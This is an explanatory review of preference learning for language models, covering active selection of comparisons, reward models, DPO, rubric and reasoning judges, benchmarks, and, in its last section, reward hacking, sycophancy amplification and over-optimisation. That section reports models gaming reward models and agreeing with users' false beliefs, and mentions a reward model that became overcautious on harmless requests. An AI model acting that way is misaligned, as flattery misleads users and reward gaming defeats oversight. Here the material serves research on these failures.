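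Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used a method called *volume removal* to learn how people want a car to drive. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out the method in detail. The reward for a drive is a weighted sum of known features, and the program keeps a probability distribution over the unknown weights. Each answer makes some weights less plausible, and the volume removed is the amount of probability that the answer takes away. Since nobody knows the answer in advance, the program looks for the pair that maximises the smaller of two averages over the possible weights:

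min { E[1 − P(A over B)], E[1 − P(B over A)] }

This is largest when the average predicted chance of choosing A is 50%. In simulation, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method learned the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose questions actively.

But an average of 50% can mean either that the candidate reward functions disagree strongly about the pair or that each of them predicts 50%. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal question by this measure, although the answer reveals nothing. In their more realistic example, a household robot is learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better divides the possible speeds in half, but nobody can see the difference.

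They propose choosing the question with the highest *expected information gain* instead:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the reward function)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two options, one of which has probability *p*, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the person's answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if their reward function were known, because people are inconsistent when the options are close.

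### A worked example

Suppose a passenger has one of two reward functions, one favouring speed and the other favouring distance from other cars. The program assigns them equal probability and can ask one of two questions.

In Question 1, a passenger chooses between a fast drive close to other cars (A) and a slow drive far from them (B). The first reward function scores A higher by 3 points, and the second scores B higher by 3 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a passenger picks A 95.3% of the time with the first reward function and 4.7% of the time with the second.

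Question 2 offers two nearly identical drives, with A slightly faster and closer. The gaps are now only 0.2 points in each direction, and the chances of picking A are 55% and 45%.

For both questions the average chance of A is 50%, so H(answer) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is 0.275 bits for question 1 and 0.993 bits for question 2.

| Measure | Question 1 | Question 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
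| Volume removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance between the two predictions | 0.205 | 0.002 |
| Information gain | 0.725 bits | 0.007 bits |

Question 1 is about a hundred times as informative as question 2. If the passenger picks A, the probability of the first reward function rises from 50% to 95% after question 1, but only to 55% after question 2. Volume removal gives both questions the same score, but ensemble disagreement, with the two reward functions as the ensemble, selects question 1.

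The program can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the gain of each question and stop when the penalty exceeds the gain for every question. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, question 1 is worth asking and question 2 is not.

In simulations of four robotics tasks, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. A user study then compared the two methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm, using 15 questions from each method. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, and on the two simulated tasks they also preferred the resulting behaviour. That is good evidence against volume removal, but the user study did not include random questions. In the simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers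 than random choice.

Finding the best question also takes time, and the rater has to wait. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore generate questions in batches. The questions that are most informative individually tend to be near-copies of each other, so one of their methods repeatedly finds the two most similar candidates and drops the less informative one. With batches, the rater answers more questions in total but waits much less.

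Another weakness of information gain is that it can select questions about details of the reward function that would not change what the agent does. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites work showing that choosing questions by uncertainty about the reward's parameters can be suboptimal. That work proposes choosing them by regret instead.

### Active choice against random choice in robotics and games

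Active choice has a mixed record outside small problems like these. Christiano and colleagues found that their ensemble method, which they described as a crude approximation, led to worse performance than random choice on some tasks. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues reported that ensemble selection did not improve on uniform random sampling and slowed updates to the reward model, so they went back to choosing clips at random.

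One possible reason is that three neural networks give a poor estimate of uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues were learning only a few weights, so they could represent the uncertainty much more accurately. Choosing clips by disagreement may also favor strange ones that have little bearing on good play.

Choosing pairs actively would also have saved little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing for the same run cost about $25. Halving the number of comparisons would have saved $18. Active choice is more attractive when each answer comes from an expensive expert, or when one person has to answer all the questions about their own preferences.

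### Results for language models in 2026

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active choice with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model generated several answers to each prompt, an automated judge compared some pairs, and the cycle repeated. The active method picked the prompts for which the model's output was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities.

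Active choice of pairs gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help preserve general capabilities. When Oh and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model to be harmless, some runs with random pairs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points on average with one of the judges. With active choice, accuracy barely changed. The benefit was much smaller for stronger models. The experiments covered only one active method and models of up to seven billion parameters, so they do not rule out gains with other methods or larger models.

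In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared more methods of choosing pairs. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 different language models and used an ensemble to estimate each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. Each method then chose one pair per prompt for an AI judge to label. They used the resulting datasets both to fine-tune a chat model with DPO and to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

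| Rule for choosing a pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that may each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One probably good answer and one probably bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The second and third rules come from research on *duelling bandits*, problems in which a program learns about options by comparing them in pairs. For fine-tuning, both did worse than random choice. Melikidze and colleagues explain that rules designed to find the best answer often pair two strong ones, which gives the model little contrast to learn from. Rules designed to pick answers with a wide gap between them did far better, and 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random ones. Random choice was much more competitive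 for training reward models, where variety seems to matter more.

This appears to conflict with the results of Oh and colleagues, whose method also favoured wide gaps. The results may differ because the pools of answers differ. Answers from 30 models of very different ability include some excellent and some terrible ones. Several answers from a single model are likely to be closer in quality, so there are fewer wide gaps.

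*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing active methods based on optimism, which favour options that might turn out to be very good, can explore inefficiently. It proposes asking about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. The proofs cover a simplified setting without prompts.

The most favourable result comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which trained a nine-billion-parameter model while collecting comparisons from a simulated rater. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of a shared reward model chose the pair its members disagreed about most. In one example, where the task was to classify the sentiment of a comment, the ensemble disagreed most about "positive" against "Neutral",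 and least about "Positive." against "Positive sentiment."

This system needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary training on 200,000. Two changes produced this tenfold reduction. The system chose its pairs actively, and it updated the reward model and the policy after every batch, whereas the ordinary method collected all its comparisons from the starting model. Asghari and colleagues found that continual updating with random pairs did much better than the ordinary method, so active choice explains only part of the reduction. They also project a thousandfold reduction at one million comparisons, but this extends a fitted curve well beyond the 200,000 prompts they had for training.

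Their system may have succeeded with uncertain pairs because it did not rely on those pairs alone to train the policy. It used the uncertain pairs to train the reward model, and also trained the policy on the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest. DPO uses the same pair both to learn what raters want and to train the policy to write. A close, uncertain pair can be useful for the first purpose but poor for the second.

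None of these three experiments used human raters to judge the selected pairs. DeepMind's simulated rater followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so its mistakes matched the reward model's assumptions. People may find it hard to judge the pairs on which an ensemble's predictions disagree, and their answers may then be less informative than the calculation assumes.

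## How preference models for text are trained and tested

Suppose a developer wants a chat assistant to give better answers to questions such as "Why does my basil keep dying?" The developer usually starts with a language model that has learned to imitate human-written answers. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each token partly at random, so running it four times on this question gives four different answers.

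### From answers to a reward model

Ranking four answers gives six comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine answers at a time, so one ranking could yield up to 36 comparisons. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training data at the expense of new cases. This happened because each answer appeared in several comparisons. Training on all the comparisons from a prompt in one step solved the problem and was faster, since the model had to process each answer only once.

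As in the summarisation project, the reward model is a copy of the language model with a new final layer. This layer outputs a score for the answer instead of a probability for each possible next token. After training the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, researchers shift the scores so that human-written answers average zero.

A reward model's accuracy improves slowly with more data and larger networks. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8.

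Even a good reward model is often wrong about individual choices. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of the comparisons made by the raters whose choices they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other raters. Two raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a rater's choice roughly as well as another rater would have. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) tested ten language models on a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score rose to 0.84 when the researchers also gave the models four measurements of each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt.

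### Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use the score is *best-of-N selection*, which shows the user only the highest-scoring of N answers. This needs no further training, but the model must generate N answers to each request instead of one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the benefit levelled off at about 128 answers in a dialogue task.

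Reinforcement learning moves most of that cost into training. The policy starts as a copy of the original language model and learns to write high-scoring answers at the first attempt. It usually maximises the average value of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer the policy wrote, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy would write this answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would. The logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) is zero if the two are equally likely to write the answer and positive if the policy is more likely to. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the policy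 is 100 times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, the logarithm is about 4.6, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses about 0.46 points.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from settling on a single way of answering and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

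Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. The starting model writes A 20% of the time and B 80%, and A scores one point higher. With β = 1, the best policy writes A 40% of the time. With β = 0.5 this rises to 65%, and with β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%.

Both OpenAI studies used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO also trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and compares each answer's actual reward with that prediction. A newer algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average also removes the arbitrary constant that training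 on comparisons leaves in each prompt's scores.

### The summarisation study and InstructGPT

The 2020 summarisation study showed that this pipeline could work well on one task. Raters gave a perfect score of 7 out of 7 to 45% of the larger model's summaries, compared with 23% of the Reddit users' own summaries and 20% of those from a model of the same size trained only to imitate the users' summaries. The larger model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model trained on news summaries, although it had been trained only on Reddit posts. However, collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor).

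Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward model on edited summaries. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

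InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the range of requests OpenAI's customers submitted. In addition to the prompts with human demonstrations and rankings, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts that needed no human answers for reinforcement learning. They trained policies of all three sizes with six-billion-parameter reward models, because training 175-billion-parameter reward models was sometimes unstable.

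Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. On tasks where answers should have used only a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did no better on tests of social bias. Raters who had supplied none of the training data favoured InstructGPT about as strongly as those who had.

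Training also made the policy worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by adding a third term to the objective, γ times the average log-probability of text from GPT-3's original training data. This term rewards the policy for still predicting that text well.

Both projects used human comparisons and a reward model that output only a number. For maths and code, a program can now often check the answer, so developers don't need a reward model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes models that score only the final answer from *process reward models*, which score intermediate steps. For open-ended questions, language models now often do part of the judging.

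### Removing the separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the formula for the best policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Replacing the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with this expression gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂:

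−log σ(β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)])

where σ is the logistic function. The two language models supply every number in it. In the example with β = 1, the probability of A rose from 20% to 40%, which implies a reward of 0.70, and that of B fell from 80% to 60%, which implies −0.30. The gap is 1, as it was under the original reward model.

Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one and gives more weight to pairs that the language model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

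On the Reddit task, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than the users' own 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The PPO models may have been a weak baseline, however. In a dialogue test, the researchers could not find settings at which a publicly available PPO model beat Pythia-2.8B, a small language model with no preference training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that their best PPO run outperformed a comparable DPO model. DPO's clearest advantage is that it is simpler to run and needs less computation, but it leaves the developer without a separate reward model for ranking new answers or filtering data.

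### Reward models that reason before judging

An ordinary reward model uses the same amount of computation for a hard proof as for a greeting. A *reasoning reward model* writes out an analysis of the answers before judging them. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes one that reasons at length about a prompt and two answers, then names the better answer. It was trained with a reward of +1 for choosing the answer marked as better and −1 otherwise, without examples of good reasoning to copy. GPT-4o labelled 80,000 of the 420,000 training pairs, and for many others a program checked which answer was correct.

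The same project trained a second judge on the same data to give its verdict immediately. The table shows the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter versions on RewardBench.

| Type of prompt | Immediate verdict | Reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Difficult chat | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 90.4 | 91.2 |

Writing out the reasoning helped a lot on reasoning problems and hurt slightly on chat. The model was also useful for choosing the best of 32 answers through a knockout tournament of 31 comparisons. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it picked a correct answer 89.8% of the time, against 56.3% for a leading conventional reward model. Some of that gap probably comes from the many maths problems in the first model's training data. *RM-R1* (2025) uses a related method, in which the judge first writes criteria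 for a chat prompt, or its own solution to a maths or coding problem, and then compares the answers against them.

More accurate verdicts do not always lead to better training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, fitted a conventional reward model and a reasoning one to the same comparisons. The reasoning model was much better at ranking answers, but most of this advantage disappeared when they used each model for reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the way verdicts are converted into scores. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, so developers usually have the reasoning model compare the answer (A) with a reference and use the probability it gives to the verdict "A is better". After the model has written an argument for A, that probability is often close to 1 whether A is slightly better or much better.

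To fix this, they have the judge compare the policy's answers with one another and reward each answer by its number of wins. If the verdicts form a cycle, they discard the verdicts with the least support in repeated judgements. The score on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat quality, rose from 35.8% to 41.3%.

Long reasoning also takes a lot of compute. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines a quick score and slower reasoning in one network that can switch between them. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) keeps a numerical score but computes it after the model has written its reasoning, and trains the reasoning to make that score more accurate. This worked better than either a score or a written verdict alone.

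### Written criteria

Developers can also state what a good answer should contain and have a language model check each point. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes fixed principles that apply to every prompt, as in Anthropic's *constitutional AI*, from criteria written for a particular prompt. A model that scores answers this way need not be trained on any comparisons. Human judgement enters through the criteria and any expert answers used to write them.

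In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt. One version of their reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses equal weights, so its reward is the share of criteria met.

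In another version, the judge reads the criteria and gives one overall score. This worked better than the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues used this version to compare sources of criteria on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations that a model grades against doctors' criteria.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Same rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
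| Criteria written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer helped about as much as criteria did, and having both was better. Models trained on criteria have an advantage on HealthBench, which uses criteria itself, but the method also improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% in relative terms. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

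Adding up points can hide important differences. Suppose the criteria for a question about chest pain are to advise calling an ambulance (essential), explain the likely causes (important) and use plain language (optional). An answer that only advises calling an ambulance scores 1.0 out of 2.0, the same as one that explains the causes in plain language but never mentions an ambulance. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from exam design that estimates an answer's quality from the whole pattern of passes and failures, giving more influence to criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. Its policy scored 1.7 points higher on average than one trained on the usual reward.

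Checking every criterion is also slow, since 16 answers and ten criteria require 160 verdicts per prompt. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that the judge can be small. A policy trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored 0.643. An eight-billion-parameter judge took 10.7 times as long, and the policy trained with it scored 0.594.

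In a small experiment reported in *Autorubric* (2026), training on criteria improved style, phrasing and format the most but left some criteria about content and facts unmet. Shan and Shao add that the wording and format of the criteria can change the scores.

### Curated data and ordinary conversations

Besides collecting more comparisons, researchers can improve the data by curating it and combining datasets. Liu and co-authors trained Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) on comparisons that people and AI systems had curated together. Its eight-billion-parameter version had the highest score on RewardBench 2, 84.1, ahead of several models with about 70 billion parameters. Malik and colleagues found that one existing dataset helped more with safety and another with factual accuracy, and that training on both gave better average results than training on either alone.

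In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of satisfaction in users' follow-up messages instead of using purpose-made comparisons. The messages came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive.

A language model sorted the messages into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers counted relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive and discarded most of the neutral messages, which left 186,000 examples at four levels. They trained a reward model to predict the probabilities that an answer's level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. An answer's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8. Unlike Bradley–Terry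 scores, these scores are on a common scale across prompts.

Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request. The researchers found and corrected only 572 such cases, but this raised the share of test pairs in which the smaller version of their reward model chose the proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. The corrections also made the model more cautious about harmless requests, where it should prefer the helpful answer to a refusal, and its accuracy on these fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

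The larger version scored 86.0 on the original RewardBench, well below the best conventional model's 95.1. It did better on a harder test of whether a reward model can ignore length and style, scoring 69.7 while the conventional models scored at most 62.8. For a given amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better model, although the model still gives a response the same score for every user.

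Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to choose training pairs for DPO. When they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight new answers from the current policy, the average over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. When they used answers collected before training began, the average rose only to 58.6. Here a separate reward model was useful even with DPO, because it could score new answers as the policy changed.

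### Testing reward models with RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is a benchmark for comparing reward models without training a new policy with each one. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers identified good answers |
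| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual accuracy | 475 | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 160 | A program checked the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria and human checks |
| Staying on topic | 495 | Wrong answers came from altered prompts |
| Ties, such as naming a colour of the rainbow | 102 | Manual checks |

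The questions with several correct answers test whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. This matters in reinforcement learning because a reward model that strongly favours "red" over "green" when both are correct would train the policy to have an arbitrary preference.

Leading models scored 20 points or more below their results on the original RewardBench. Precise instructions were especially hard, and even Skywork-Reward-V2 got only 66.3% of them right.

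Malik and colleagues then checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predicted practical results, and found that they did for best-of-16 selection. One language model wrote 16 answers to each question in seven other tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the accuracy of its selections was 0.87.

The benchmark was much less informative about results from reinforcement learning. The researchers trained policies with 17 of the reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as a comparable DPO model, which averaged 60.3. Some reward models with high benchmark scores did badly. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the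 policy had different starting models, even when both starting models were built on the same base model, Llama 3.1. They also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning.

One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-N selection, much like the benchmark, only requires the reward model to rank answers from an unchanged language model. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the language model, and the reward model may be less reliable on the new answers. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers doing reinforcement learning to use the top-scoring reward model's training recipe within their own setup rather than simply download the model.

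## What goes wrong when a language model is trained against a preference model

A reward model can rank a fixed set of answers well and still be a bad target for training. Training favours whatever scores highly, and some answers score highly for reasons mostly unrelated to quality. When a policy raises its score this way without improving, researchers call it *reward hacking*. Some of the errors that cause it arise in fitting the reward model, and better data would reduce them. Others come from the raters, who sometimes approve of wrong answers.

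### Length, formatting, confidence and agreement

A comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not why. If thorough answers tend to be long, a reward model can predict many comparisons from length alone, and the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't discourage this. The model can also rely on bullet points, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Preferred and rejected answers may differ only slightly on average in such features. In Anthropic's public comparisons, Oprea and Bâra found that preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

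Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how strongly such features affect a model's choices. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length or jargon, while changing as little else as possible. They showed the pairs to four reward models and three chat models acting as judges, and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models chose the version with more list formatting 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across five features, their choices contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

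People liked the lists too, so the high figure for lists is less worrying than it looks. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. The training data explain part of this disagreement. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons where only one answer used jargon, raters picked that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have greatly amplified mild tendencies like this.

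More recent reward models have similar problems. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one ranked first on RewardBench 2. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model had answered correctly. The models then favored the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

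Length bias now sometimes favours short answers. The oldest of the five preference models favoured long answers to school maths problems, but several newer ones penalised them enough to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied which comparisons a reward model memorises. They trained the same small model 25 times on overlapping parts of a dataset, so that each comparison was included in 20 runs and left out of five. They measured memorisation by how much training on a comparison raised the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. For example, a rise from 0.55 to 0.95 would give a score of 0.40.

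Verhoeven and colleagues found that the model memorised pairs in which the rater strongly preferred one answer. Ideally, it would learn general rules for these obvious cases and memorise the difficult exceptions. Widening the gap between the two answers' scores on an easy pair reliably reduces the training loss but hardly helps with new pairs.

The reward models also memorised incidental details of how the data was collected. In one dataset, 21 language models had written the answers, and which one wrote an answer was the strongest predictor of memorisation. In the other, the reward models picked up on a group of raters who came almost entirely from a second wave of recruitment. On unseen pairs, the reward models relied on length and on whether the answer complied with the request, so they had to memorise the cases where a rater preferred a brief answer or a refusal. These associations are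 not proven causes, but they suggest why a reward model can do well on test data from the same source as its training data and badly elsewhere.

Some reward models are simple enough for researchers to see such habits directly. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward built from a rubric. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it has a separate weight for each kind of behaviour, which researchers can inspect and constrain. The researchers fitted the weights to preferences that the language model Gemma expressed while following the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The weight on sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. When the researchers required undesirable behaviours to have zero or negative weights, the reward became less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

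### How training amplifies a small bias

Suppose that, in the earlier example with two possible answers, A endorses a user's false belief and B corrects it. The reward model scores A one point higher than B. With the same reward model, training raises the share of answers that endorse the belief from 20% to 40% when β = 1, and to more than 99.9% when β = 0.1.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for answers that agree with the belief than for answers that correct it. When β is small, a few answers with very high scores dominate that average, so training can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average. However, training has little agreement to amplify if the starting model almost never endorses the false belief.

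To measure how often reward models favor sycophancy, researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As N increased, best-of-N selection chose sycophantic answers more often on those questions and less often on the rest. A developer could run a check like this before training to find out which questions are at risk.

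Collecting more of the same comparisons would only make the reward model reproduce the raters' bias more accurately. Shapira and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and raters whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when the raters' own choices do.

### Over-optimisation

Even with unbiased raters, a reward model fitted to limited data is only an approximation, and optimising against it for long enough can make answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised policies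 against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

best-of-N: *d*(*u* − *v* *d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*u* − *v* log *d*)

The constants *u* and *v* differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. With made-up values of *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. It falls to 0.8 at *d* = 4, which would take about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

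Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score two points above the mean on the proxy then score, on average, one point above the mean on the gold score, which is still an improvement. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, but not at the lengths the policy eventually reaches.

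Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller policies. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

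Overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, of models trained with such methods. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

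Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

With few comparisons, log M is the smaller term, and moving the policy further from its starting point brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. When K is small, extra comparisons don't help. K should therefore grow with log M, which means each tenfold increase in data justifies only a fixed addition to K. Returns also diminish quickly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

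Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with best-of-N selection, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while √M explained 80.3%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. But they used no human judgements, and they replaced reinforcement learning with an idealised calculation of its result.

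Both studies measure the gap between a proxy and a gold model, so they cannot detect a gap between the gold model and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after an extra feedback signal apparently made the model more sycophantic (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

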